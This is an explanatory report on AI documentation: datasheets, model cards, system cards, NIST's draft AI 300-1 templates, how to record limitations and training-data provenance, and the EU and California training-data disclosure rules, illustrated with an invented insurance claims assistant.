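# Documenting AI systems: limitations, training data, monitoring results and independent review

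## What AI documentation records and who relies on it

AI documentation is a developer's written account of what went into a dataset, model or finished AI product, what it is for, how it did in tests, where it fails and how it has behaved since release. Some of this documentation is a single public page, but much of it is kept inside the company.

Documentation is needed because developers know more about their systems than the people who rely on them. The developer knows which data the model learned from, which tests its engineers ran or dropped, and what changed in last month's update. A customer can try the product on a few hundred of its own cases. A regulator may see less, and a member of the public whose loan or claim passes through the system usually sees nothing. For the rest, they all take the word of a developer with a product to sell. The value of the documentation therefore depends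 heavily on the evidence behind it and on whether anyone outside the company has checked.

A dataset is a collection of data in a shared format, such as a year of claim letters. A model is only the trained architecture and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A system is the model plus whatever turns it into a working product, such as filters, written instructions, tools and data stores. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) set the same boundary for a model in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a draft standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so a filter that checks the model's output is not part of the model. The boundary matters because a component can behave differently once it is part of a larger system, as Winecoff and Bogen note in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024).

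A documentation artifact is any record that describes one of these things. NIST has asked reviewers whether they know a clearer term. The evidence file is the set of internal records that support each statement in an artifact, such as test logs and data licences. In a third-party review, people who neither work for the developer nor buy its product examine what the developer has stated.

In an invented example, a developer sells insurers an assistant that summarizes the papers in a claim for the handler who decides what to pay. The assistant runs in 1,000,000 sessions a quarter (all figures in this example are also invented). Handlers often read the summary and skip the papers. If the assistant omits an earlier injury or reports a denial as an admission, the insurer may pay the wrong amount and nobody will have a reason to check. The insurer's staff can compare a few summaries with the papers,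 but they cannot tell from that whether the developer ever tested the assistant on handwritten letters.

### From datasheets to system cards

In 2018, within about seven months, researchers proposed three formats that later work still builds on. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) adapted a practice from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Datasets had no equivalent, although their flaws spread into every model trained on them. The paper provides questions about a dataset's purpose, collection, cleaning, distribution and maintenance, worded to require more than a yes or no. Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to read the questions before collecting data and to answer them without automation, since much of the purpose was to make people think. They acknowledged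 that a datasheet does not verify or prove what a dataset contains.

Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, all at IBM Research, proposed in *FactSheets* (2018) that AI services come with a supplier's declaration of conformity. Many manufacturers issue these declarations, often without any law requiring it, to set out a product's lineage and the safety and performance tests it has undergone. The paper also made the service, as the customer buys it, the unit of description. A FactSheet covers the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and provenance.

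The model card followed in October, when Mitchell and colleagues published *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). Until then, people had compared models mainly by their scores over a whole test set, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022). In a model card, the developer reports results separately for each group or condition that might matter, and for combinations of them, along with the model's intended and out-of-scope uses. Mitchell and colleagues meant the card to be short, a page or two according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). They wrote two as examples, one for a detector of smiles in photographs and one for a classifier of toxic comments.

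Datasheets and model cards both became popular. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) counts more than 2,000 citations for each, and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, has adopted the model card. There is much less evidence that the forms help. Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and found that only eight came with empirical evidence about their use. The trials of datasheets, FactSheets and model cards consisted of filling in the form for one or two examples, and IBM's two examples for FactSheets were fictitious services. These trials showed that a person can complete the form, but when the formats came out, nobody had tested whether they help readers make better decisions.

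These forms of documentation later did not fit general-purpose models well, since people can use such models for almost any task. *EvalCards* (2025) describes three problems. The guidance for model cards predates general-purpose models and has no dedicated place for safety evaluations. Datasheets describe the data but not the model tested with it. Service-level documents may cover several models at once, which makes it hard to tell which model a test result belongs to.

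Large laboratories now publish system cards, longer reports that usually accompany a release and describe how the developer tested the system and what risks it found. The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026), a blog post without a named author, lists the usual contents as capability and safety evaluations, risk classifications, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. According to the post, OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reports more than 5,000 hours of testing by over 400 outside experts. System cards thus added an account of a deliberate search for harm, which the 2018 formats had barely provided for. The post criticizes the cards because the laboratory chooses what to include and no independent auditor checks it. The number of hours also doesn't show how many problems the testers found.

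### Four readers and one evidence file

The developer's own staff need the most detail. An engineer about to retrain the claims assistant has to know which scanned letters the previous team threw out, and why. Those reasons can't be recovered from the finished model, so Winecoff and Bogen advise teams to write them down as they work. Some evidence suggests that staff notice more when they have such notes. In a study by Boyd that Winecoff and Bogen describe, 23 practitioners worked through a scenario with a dataset, and those who also received its documentation were more likely to spot ethical problems unprompted. Both groups had trouble working out what to do next.

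The main weakness of dataset documentation is that its writers have little incentive to do it well. They are often not the ones who will use it, and their promotion seldom depends on it. Studies of companies have found staff copying text from another system's documentation.

An insurer considering buying the assistant has a narrower question: whether it suits the insurer's own claims. The insurer wants to know what kinds of claim the developer tested, which uses the developer rules out and whom to call when something breaks. It should not see the names in the training letters, and the developer will not give a customer its trade secrets. Writing for this reader is hard. Winecoff and Bogen cite an experiment by Crisan and colleagues in which non-technical practitioners used documentation to judge a model's risks, and a significant share misunderstood the model's basic purpose.

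Regulators mostly want to establish who decided what, on which evidence, and whether that met the rules, so a summary is little use to them without the underlying records. NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024), from the US agency for telecommunications and information policy, treats documentation as a critical input to any evaluation, internal or external. The accounting firm PwC told the agency that an audit would require, among other things, information on the governance structure, the development process, the training data and the steps taken to prepare them, the data the system uses in operation, test results from throughout development, and the design and results of any recalibration. NTIA agreed in general that developers should keep records through development and deployment and for a number of years afterwards. The law firm DLA Piper suggested three years, and a group of music-industry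 bodies suggested at least seven. The longer period looks safer for the claims assistant, since a dispute over a payment can surface years after the handler read the summary.

The public gets the least documentation. A policyholder may want to know that software summarised her claim, what mistakes it tends to make and where she can complain. The developer cannot show her another claimant's medical history, and it has good reason not to publish details that would help someone write a claim letter that fools the software.

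Winecoff and Bogen give arguments for and against using one document for all four groups. A single document is easier to keep current and leaves no doubt about which version has authority, but it may suit no one in particular. Amironesei and Dunietz expect organisations to keep internal documentation that is more thorough than anything they release, and to draw on it for the public, business partners and regulators. This seems right, provided every version is drawn from the same evidence file and doesn't contradict it, even if it leaves things out. Suppose the public page gives an error rate of 4% on claims with handwritten letters and the insurer's version gives 6% (both figures invented). Someone at the developer should be able to check the file and find either that the two rates count different things or that one of them is wrong.

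### NIST's draft standard, AI 300-1

NIST AI 300-1, by Amironesei and Dunietz, is an attempt to standardise the public version. NIST released it in July 2026 as an initial public draft of a "zero draft", a proposal that NIST makes as complete as it can, with rounds of public comment, before passing it to standards organisations. Those organisations work slowly and draw on a limited range of people, and NIST hopes that starting from a good text will help with both problems. This draft goes first to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. INCITS/AI has to propose it to SC 42, which has to accept it. From then on NIST expects to be "just one voice among many", so the eventual standard could look quite different.

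Following the document is voluntary. It uses the word "shall", which marks a requirement in ISO's conventions, but the requirement binds only those who claim to conform. A developer that claims conformity but omits a required field has made an invalid claim. The document has two basic templates, one for datasets and one for models, and most of the fields are optional. To conform to them, a developer must include the required fields and ensure that the contents of each completed field match its description. Conformity does not require an outside check of those contents, and the document only recommends, with the word "should", that statements be correct.

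NIST took comments until September 16, and its project page describes the next revision as "possibly final". ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) identifies organisations without the resources to build their own templates as a group that may benefit soonest. No revision had appeared by early December 2026. It may carry a different label, because in a bulletin of November 9, NIST (2026) announced a draft on attacks against machine learning as a "Super Intelligence (SI)" report, whereas the July document had "AI" in its number.

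The scope covers public-facing documentation of datasets and models, whether or not the datasets and models are public. It leaves whole systems for later, as NIST's earlier *Extended Outline* (2025) did.

The draft's most useful idea is probably its separation of process from artifact. The process is everything an organisation does to produce and maintain a document, and the artifact is the document itself. Amironesei and Dunietz sort the effects by imagining one without the other. If a company did all the work but threw the document away before release, it would still have spent the time, and its teams would still understand their own model better. If an accurate document appeared from nowhere, outsiders could still use it to find the model, judge whether it suited them, or attack it. Accountability, privacy, trade secrets, legal duties and trust depend on both process and artifact. The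 process can affect privacy even if nothing is published. A team that compiles a description of the claim letters may notice that it should do more to hide people's identities, and fix that, but the compiling may also let a colleague identify claimants without permission.

The authors seem too hopeful about trust. They think outsiders will likely trust a model more if they believe its makers expected to publish documentation while working on it, even if the document never comes out. Perhaps some will, but an insurer who never sees the document has learned only that the developer says there was a process.

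Their advice on managing documentation addresses several of the failures that Winecoff and Bogen found. They recommend that organisations start documenting at the design stage and revise as they go, spread the writing among the people who did the work, and appoint a "documentarian" to coordinate them. They also recommend that managers set aside time for documentation and count it in performance reviews.

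They name eight qualities for the artifact. A correct artifact makes factual, precise statements that rest on evidence. Whether it is comprehensible depends on the reader, since detail that one reader needs can confuse another. An informative artifact contains as much as its audience needs to act, and a judicious one leaves out what is irrelevant, private, proprietary or unlawful to disclose. A fresh artifact matches the current version of the dataset or model and clearly dates any information added after release. An interoperable one has a conventional structure that both people and machines can read. The artifact should also be findable and available. Finally, it should be maintainable, which means building it from parts that someone can replace without rewriting the rest.

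The authors describe four common conflicts among these. Three involve informativeness. First, more detail about training data helps a would-be user but may also expose the people in the data or help an attacker. Second, a longer document is harder to understand and takes more work to maintain. Separate versions for separate readers are easier to understand but add to the maintenance. Third, the more a document contains, the more of it can go out of date, which would soon be a problem if the claims assistant changed every few weeks. The fourth conflict is between documenting continuously and keeping the workload bearable. NIST does not rank these and leaves each organisation to decide according to its context and objectives.

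That is reasonable for length and upkeep, but less so for judiciousness, because the organisation deciding what is too sensitive to publish might also be embarrassed by the missing detail. If the claims developer leaves out its results on handwritten letters, a policyholder cannot tell whether it was protecting claimants or hiding poor results. The developer can at least state on the public page that it has withheld the results and why, and let a reviewer bound to confidentiality check that reason against the evidence file.

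## Recording assumptions and limitations

Suppose the developer of the claims assistant warns on its public page that the product "may be less reliable on handwritten letters". The developer may have tried such letters and got bad results, it may never have tried them, or its lawyers may just want insurers to keep handwritten claims away from the product. An insurer would respond differently in each case but can't tell from the warning which one applies.

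Warnings like this don't distinguish between assumptions, known failures, untested conditions, uses the developer rules out, and uncertainty in the measurements. The claims assistant can illustrate each of these, using invented examples and figures.

An assumption is something the developer takes to be true and relies on when making a claim about the system. The developer of the claims assistant assumes that insurers upload the whole policy. If an insurer uploads only the first page, the assistant cannot report exclusions on later pages, and the developer's test results no longer apply. The insurer can check this assumption much more easily than the developer can.

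A known failure is one the developer has seen. For example, when a file describes two accidents, the assistant sometimes assigns the injuries from one to the other. The insurer can then have a handler read those files in full.

If nobody has tried the assistant on handwritten letters, they are an untested condition, though it might handle them well. A developer can't list every untested condition, so it is easier to state the tested range ("typed claims in English") and let readers treat everything else as untested. Some conditions fall between tested and untested. *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (2025), a template for industrial time-series models, gives the example of rare events that a developer has only simulated because they have not yet happened in practice.

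The developer decides which uses to rule out. For example, it might forbid insurers to use the assistant to judge whether a claimant is lying. The documentation should include the reason, which could be poor test results, the law or ethics. If the reason is a known failure, that failure needs its own entry, because it may affect permitted uses too.

Measurement uncertainty comes from the limits of the test. If the developer checks 200 summaries and finds errors in 8, the measured error rate is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 8%. Testing more summaries would narrow that range without improving the assistant.

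Even careful work on documentation blurs these distinctions. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) lists 217 documentation items drawn from 240 popular projects and earlier formats. It has separate items for intended use, out-of-scope use and limitations, but its principle on explaining uncertainty covers limits, biases and error margins together. Some documents omit these subjects altogether. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found no text on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse in 6 of 18 popular model cards.

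### NIST's model template

Amironesei and Dunietz's template for documenting models has eight main fields, of which only Identifying Descriptors is mandatory. That field must contain enough information for a reader to tell which model the document describes. Intended Use, Design and Evaluation are optional, so a developer can conform to the template without reporting any tests or weaknesses.

The draft also has a default profile, a fuller version of the template that splits the main fields into subfields. In the profile, those three fields are recommended rather than optional, so a developer should normally fill them in but can still conform without them. The profile has a place for most of the five things.

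| What to record | Nearest field in the default model profile | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Design, which covers "technical assumptions" | Recommended, but with no subfield for assumptions |
| Known failure | Limitations | Recommended if the developer knows of likely uses for which the model is technically ill suited |
| Known failure found in testing | Performance Limitations | Recommended if users might not notice the problem themselves |
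| Untested condition | No field of its own; Performance Limitations mentions "gaps" that evaluation has revealed | As above |
| Ruled-out use | Out-of-Scope Use | Optional |
| Measurement uncertainty | Evaluation Reliability Metrics and Results, which may include confidence intervals | Optional |

The conditions on Limitations and Performance Limitations give developers an incentive to test less, because those who test less have less to report. A developer that has never tested the assistant on handwritten letters doesn't know that it is ill suited to them, so the profile doesn't recommend disclosing that limitation. NIST could fix this by requiring one line on the range of conditions tested, which developers could write without running new tests.

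A few related entries are required or recommended in certain cases. If outsiders can use the model under specific terms, the developer must include the licence, with any restrictions on use. Listing permitted uses for which the model is poorly suited remains optional. A developer that reports separate evaluations for several tasks must state which intended use each one assessed. The profile also recommends including analyses of risk and impact once someone has publicly traced harm to this model or a similar one, which is rather late for a first entry.

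However, Amironesei and Dunietz allow any interested party to write a stricter profile that makes optional fields mandatory for a particular setting. A group of insurers could write a profile for claims software that requires developers to report known failures, the range tested and a margin of error, and then buy only from those that conform.

### The actuaries' advice

Insurers already have more detailed advice from the actuarial profession. The International Actuarial Association's *Documentation of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems* (2025) is for people who develop and validate models. The association says the paper is not a professional standard and is not binding. It also says the level of detail in documentation should depend on how important, risky and complex the model is.

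The association suggests recording where data is missing, out of date or not detailed enough, along with biases and constraints in data collection. Actuaries should then explain how these weaknesses could affect the model and the decisions based on it, and what they did to reduce them.

Actuaries should state the model's assumptions and limitations and what these mean in real use. A model of how policyholders behave, built for one insurance product, may not apply to another. Actuaries should also describe what could go wrong if someone misuses the output or relies on incorrect output, including financial losses and breaches of regulation. If part of the model comes from another company, they should record how they dealt with that part's limitations and filters. This could matter for the claims assistant, since a filter that blocks descriptions of violence might also remove the details of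 an assault from a summary.

The association's best request in the paper is that actuaries list every improvement they have identified, with the reason for it and the effect that its absence has on current results. Most development teams already keep such a list. If the claims team's list includes the task "read exclusions that appear in tables", the team knows that its current summaries leave out those exclusions, and it should tell insurers.

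The paper is weaker on the difference between assumptions and limitations. It puts both under one heading and at one point treats assumptions as part of the limitations. But an assumption may be true, and then it does the user no harm. A developer can find out how much an assumption matters by deliberately violating it, for example by removing the exclusions page from some test files and counting how many summaries warn that a page is missing. The association asks for stress tests and sensitivity analyses as part of measuring performance, but it doesn't connect them to particular assumptions. It also doesn't ask for a margin of error on any result.

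### Writing a useful entry

An entry on a limitation should give the condition under which the problem occurs, the evidence for it, the size of the effect, the consequence for the user, and the event that would make the entry out of date. An entry such as "The assistant may make mistakes" is too general to be useful because it is true of every assistant.

Suppose the developer has noticed that summaries sometimes omit an exclusion clause, the part of a policy that lists what the insurer won't pay for. It tests 2,000 English claims and finds the omission in 62. These figures, and all later ones for this test, are invented.

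The condition comes first because it determines which cases the rate is calculated from. If all 2,000 policies contained an exclusion clause, the assistant failed in 3.1% of the cases where it could fail. If only 800 did, the same 62 omissions are a failure rate of 7.75%. The entry should therefore specify "typed English claims under policies with an exclusion clause" if that is what the developer tested.

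As evidence, the entry should give the version tested, the date and who compared the summaries with the papers, and point to the log in the evidence file. If the only evidence is a handful of complaints, they are still worth reporting, but should be described as complaints because nobody can calculate an error rate from them.

The size of the effect needs a margin of error. One common method, Wilson's interval, takes the measured rate *p*, the number of cases *n* and a constant *z*, which is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

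$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With *p* = 0.031 and *n* = 2,000, this gives about 2.4% to 4.0%. If the developer repeated the test many times on fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for chance variation between samples. It depends on the assumption that the test claims resemble the insurer's own, and it doesn't allow for omissions that the people checking the summaries missed.

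A handler who reads only the summary may therefore approve a payment that the policy excludes. If all 1,000,000 sessions in a quarter involved claims like these, about 31,000 summaries would lack an exclusion. The handler can guard against this by reading the exclusions in the policy itself before approving a payment, and the entry should include this precaution.

Finally, the developer lists the events that would make the result out of date. For the claims assistant, these would include a new model, new instructions to the model, or an insurer rewriting its policies. The International Actuarial Association similarly asks for the events that should trigger a review of the model. Without this list, an entry can remain in the documentation long after it stops being true.

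The finished entry might read:

> In September 2026, the developer tested version 4 of the assistant on 2,000 typed English claims under policies with an exclusion clause. Two claims handlers compared each summary with the claim papers and found that the assistant had omitted an exclusion clause in 62 (3.1%, 95% interval about 2.4% to 4.0%). Anyone approving a payment should therefore read the policy's exclusions first. The developer did not test handwritten claims. This result is no longer valid if the model, its instructions or the policy wording changes.

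A small trial would not justify deleting the sentence about handwriting. If the developer tested the system on 30 handwritten claims and found no omissions, the true omission rate could still be close to 10%. An accurate entry would read "no omissions in 30 handwritten claims" and include that upper limit.

### Caveats as legal cover

One objection to recording limitations is that long lists of caveats protect the developer in court but inform nobody. There is some evidence that they fail to inform, at least for general warnings. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students ambiguous cases to diagnose. After each diagnosis, the students saw advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the alternative. Those who also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with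 15.3% for those who didn't. However, the trial was too small to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction, and the students gave the advice little weight to begin with, so the warning could not have reduced its influence by much.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, got a less bleak result. They had 400 people answer logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o, a language model. For some of them, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. The reminder made people better at telling good advice from bad on the logic questions, but not on the jars. The median session lasted under ten minutes, whereas a claims handler would see the reminder dozens of times a day. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to ignore a warning they see all the time.

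Specific warnings look more promising. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, and some had help from a simulated AI that they were told was 90% accurate. A third group had the same help plus short notes, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", which appeared only beside the kinds of item where the AI did badly.

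People with the notes were more accurate than people working alone in two of the three tasks. In the third, satellite images, people working alone already got about 90% right. But overall, people with the notes did not do significantly better than people who had the AI without notes, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the notes. The best evidence for the notes comes from two woodpecker species that the AI usually confused. People who saw only the AI's answer did worse on these birds than people working alone, while people who also had the notes did not.

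The hotel reviews show why an entry should include the consequence for the user. On reviews with more than three exclamation marks, the AI was right only 20% of the time, and the notes included this figure. Every review was either genuine or fake, so people could have reversed the AI's answer and been right 80% of the time, but the notes did not significantly improve their accuracy on those reviews. Cabrera and colleagues think the notes probably left people unsure whether to override the AI. For the claims assistant, an entry that includes "read the policy's exclusions" is better than one that gives only the 3.1% figure.

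Cabrera and colleagues also recommend keeping warnings short and limiting them to common or serious problems. That conflicts with completeness, and leaving things out carries a risk. In their experiment, people tended to rely on the AI more where no warning appeared, which helped because the AI was accurate on those items. In a real product, an item may lack a warning only because nobody tested it. A sensible compromise is to show the handler the few serious failures when they matter, state the tested range in one line beside them, and keep the full list in the documentation.

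Amironesei and Dunietz give protection from liability as one reason for stating licence terms in dataset documentation. Wanting this protection does no harm if the entry is specific. But a precise error rate also proves that the developer knew about the problem, so a cautious lawyer may prefer "may make mistakes". Insurers can counter this by asking for the rate before they sign.

### Weaknesses that help attackers

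A detailed list of weaknesses also helps people who want to exploit them. For example, a dishonest claimant who learned that the assistant skips text in tables could put facts that weaken the claim in a table.

People who defend disclosure often point to computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, discuss Swire's argument that public knowledge of software code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret and publicity gets programmers to fix them. They also cite Shapiro and Siegel, who found that the effect of disclosure depends on whether attackers are likely to know already and whether openness leads to repairs.

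Flaws in AI models are harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software. A programmer can often patch ordinary code, but Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews with AI practitioners who fixed one problem and then found the model failing elsewhere. A published weakness in a model may therefore go unfixed for months. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), which is mainly about releasing whole models, argues that, in general, publishing a weakness does less good the harder it is to fix.

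Whether attackers already know a system's weaknesses depends on who can use it. Anyone can probe a public chatbot, so hiding its weaknesses achieves little. The objection to disclosing weaknesses is stronger for the claims assistant, because claimants never see its summaries and would struggle to discover its tendencies on their own.

Even so, it justifies withholding much less than a developer might like. The handler needs to know how often the assistant omits exclusions and what to check. This information is little help to a fraudster, and a handler who reads the exclusions can catch what the assistant missed without any change to the model. The developer can keep the trick that causes the omission, such as a particular page layout, off the public page until it has a fix, since that is what a fraudster would need.

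It can also commit in advance to the details it withholds. The AI company Anthropic does this for flaws its models find in other people's software. Its public ledger lists a hash of each finding, which is a string of characters computed from the finding's text. Nobody can feasibly recover the text from the hash, but once the text is public, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text is unchanged. The ledger shows only the hash and a date until the software's maintainers have been notified, and more detail as disclosure proceeds. When Anthropic announced its model Mythos Preview, it published hashes for many unpatched flaws and promised to publish the specifics after the flaws were fixed.

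The claims developer could do the same with its page layouts, adding random characters to each text before hashing it so that nobody could guess a short description and check it against the hash. It should also have someone else record the date, because the dates in Anthropic's ledger come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared. Hashes also won't reveal a weakness that the developer never entered in the ledger.

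## Recording training data

The developer of the claims assistant has to record the provenance of its training data as it works, meaning where the data came from, what rights apply to it, and what the developer did to it before training. Each step between the source and the training run discards information, so provenance is harder to recover later than test results, which the developer can reproduce by running the tests again.

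Suppose the developer collects 500,000 letters from insurers to train the assistant (all figures about its data are invented). For each batch, it should record who supplied the letters, when and how they arrived, and what period they cover. Insurers delete old files, so in two years there may be no originals to check the copies against. Many websites have a file that lists the parts that crawlers, the programs that download pages in bulk, should leave alone. When the developer downloads pages from such a site, it should also record what this file contained that day, because the site can change the file at any time and the saved pages don't show its contents.

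A letter doesn't show its licence terms either, so the developer should keep each contract with its end date, the uses it permits and a list of the letters it covers. An insurer that holds a claimant's letter may have no right to license it for training, so the developer should also record why it believed the insurer had that right. If the developer relied on the claimants' consent, it needs the wording they agreed to and a way to find each person's letters in case someone withdraws.

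Filtered data alone may not explain a later failure. Suppose 40,000 of the 500,000 letters are handwritten, and a filter for bad scans removes 40,000 letters, 24,000 of them handwritten. The share of handwritten letters falls from 8% to about 3.5%, which might be why the assistant later struggles with handwriting. Anyone who sees only the remaining 460,000 letters can tell that handwriting is rare, but not whether insurers seldom receive handwritten letters or the filter removed most of them. The developer should keep the filter's version and settings, the number of letters of each kind before and after filtering and, if it has the right to, a sample of the removed letters.

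Developers also remove duplicates, partly because a model tends to memorise text that is repeated many times in its training data. The record should include how similar two texts had to be to count as duplicates, and the source of every copy, including deleted ones. If a developer finds the same policy wording in a licensed batch and on a website, and keeps only the licensed copy, the dataset no longer shows that the developer scraped the site. The same record can show whether the developer checked the training data for copies of its test claims, since such copies would inflate the test results.

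People may then label the letters, for example by marking the exclusions that a good summary would mention. The developer should keep the labeling instructions and each person's answer. If three handlers label a letter and the developer keeps only the majority view, a two-to-one split looks the same as full agreement. If another model wrote some of the letters, the developer should record that model's name, version and instructions, and mark each of those letters as synthetic, since nobody can reliably identify them later.

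In the last step, mixing, the developer decides how much of each source the model sees, in what order and how many times. A small dataset repeated ten times can affect the model more than its size suggests, and nobody can tell from the files on disk that it was repeated. The developer should save the proportions for each stage of training, and also the log of the actual run, because the run may have departed from the plan.

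### NIST's dataset template

The dataset template in Amironesei and Dunietz's draft has seven main fields: Identifying Descriptors, Intended Use, Usage Rights and Restrictions, Composition and Provenance, Evaluation, Maintenance and Monitoring, and Dataset Governance. As in the model template, only the first is mandatory. Composition and Provenance is recommended, so a developer can follow the template without disclosing where any of its data came from.

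The default profile for datasets is stricter. It makes Composition and Provenance mandatory, but a mandatory main field only has to contain something. The subfield on sensitive data is mandatory if the developer knows that the dataset contains personally identifiable information, as claim letters do. The subfield on the period the data describes is mandatory if the data concerns events from a particular time. Data Sources is only recommended. If there are too many sources to list, the developer should still describe what kinds it used and how a source came to be included. The method of acquisition, such as a licence or scraping, and the chain of custody are optional.

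The profile covers most of the later steps if they took place. It recommends describing the filtering and cleaning, the annotators, how the developer handled agreement between them, and the consent procedures if the collection would call for informed consent. For synthetic data, it recommends stating which software generated the data and what portion of the dataset is synthetic. A gap in coverage, such as the missing handwriting, belongs under the dataset's limitations if users might not notice it themselves. Deduplication has no separate field, but it would fit under preprocessing.

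Neither template covers the proportions in which datasets are mixed, because these aren't a property of any one dataset. They would fit best in the model template's optional Training field, whose description already mentions the datasets, preprocessing, training objectives and settings. A subfield for each dataset's share at each stage of training would be easy to add.

### The European Commission's template

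Companies voluntarily disclose little about their training data, and they tended to score poorly on it in all three editions of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Two laws now require some disclosure. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of its training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). This requirement covers open-source models and every stage of training, but not documents that a system only looks up in use, so it wouldn't cover the policies that insurers upload to the claims assistant.

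The form's first section identifies the provider, the model, any model it modifies, and the date the provider's model reached the EU market. The provider then selects a size range for each kind of data. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The largest corpus in the middle range is 10,000 times the size of the smallest. The section also covers the types of content, the languages and the latest date of collection.

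The second section covers the sources, with a different level of detail for each.

| Source | What the provider must disclose | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" dataset; a general description of the rest | Names of the smaller datasets |
| Data licensed commercially from rightsholders | Whether there are any such licences, and whether the data is text, images, audio or video | Who licensed it, what it contains and how much there is |
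| Other private datasets from third parties | Names of the main ones if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that are not publicly known |
| Data the provider scraped | Crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour; dates; types of site; the top 10% of web domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains, and individual pages |
| User data | Whether it came from use of the AI or from other products, and a description of those products | Amounts, and customer data for fine-tuning a model for a specific purpose |
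| Synthetic data | Names of the generating models if they are on the market; a description of any others | Amounts |
| Anything else, such as digitised paper or human labels | A description in prose | Amounts |

A third section covers what the provider did to respect copyright holders' opt-outs from text and data mining and to remove illegal content. It does not cover filtering meant to make the model more capable.

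A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of that kind used in training, measured after filtering. The provider is not allowed to split a dataset to get under the limit. But a provider that used 34 separate public text datasets of equal size wouldn't have to name any of them, because each would make up about 2.9% of the total.

The rule on domains produces longer lists. A provider that scraped 5 million domains would have to list 500,000. A small or medium-sized company that scraped the same number would list 1,000, because it has to list only 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Domains are ranked by amount of content, so a small site about insurance disputes would probably not appear on either list. The European Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a domain that isn't listed, but this is voluntary.

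Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can check whether a provider filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether the provider used a particular work. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2027 to comply. They may leave gaps in the form, with a justification, where the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve.

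### California's AB 2013

California's law applies to generative AI systems, including free ones, that are available to Californians and were released or substantially updated since the start of 2022. Since January 1, 2026, their developers have had to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that addresses twelve topics. The court ruling quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the topics.

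Four topics describe the data: the sources or owners of the datasets, how the datasets serve the system's purpose, the number of data points (ranges are acceptable), and the types of data point. Another four cover rights and privacy. The developer must state whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, whether it bought or licensed the datasets, and whether they contain personal information or aggregate consumer information. The rest cover the data's history: any cleaning or processing and its purpose, the collection period, the dates of first use, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

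AB 2013 has no threshold for naming a dataset and doesn't require a list of web domains. It covers data cleaning in general, whereas the EU form covers only the removal of illegal content and respect for opt-outs. Developers have published only brief disclosures under AB 2013. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018.

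California's AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. A legislative committee's analysis identified the state's Unfair Competition Law as a likely means of enforcement, and the state's Justice Department has requested money to enforce AB 2013. In January, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) described the law as modest on its face and not yet enforced.

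xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, challenged the law in court in the last days of 2025. It argued that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, takes its trade secrets and is too vague. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continues. He thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products. In that case, the state would have to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary. In response to the vagueness claim, he noted that xAI's own complaint used the word "dataset" without difficulty.

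Bernal found that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" under that test, though not a likelihood. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make use of information about the datasets, but he left open the possibility that evidence could show high-level summaries are of little use. This could become a problem for the state, which defends the law as a light burden because the summaries are so general. The more general they are, the harder it is to show that they help consumers choose.

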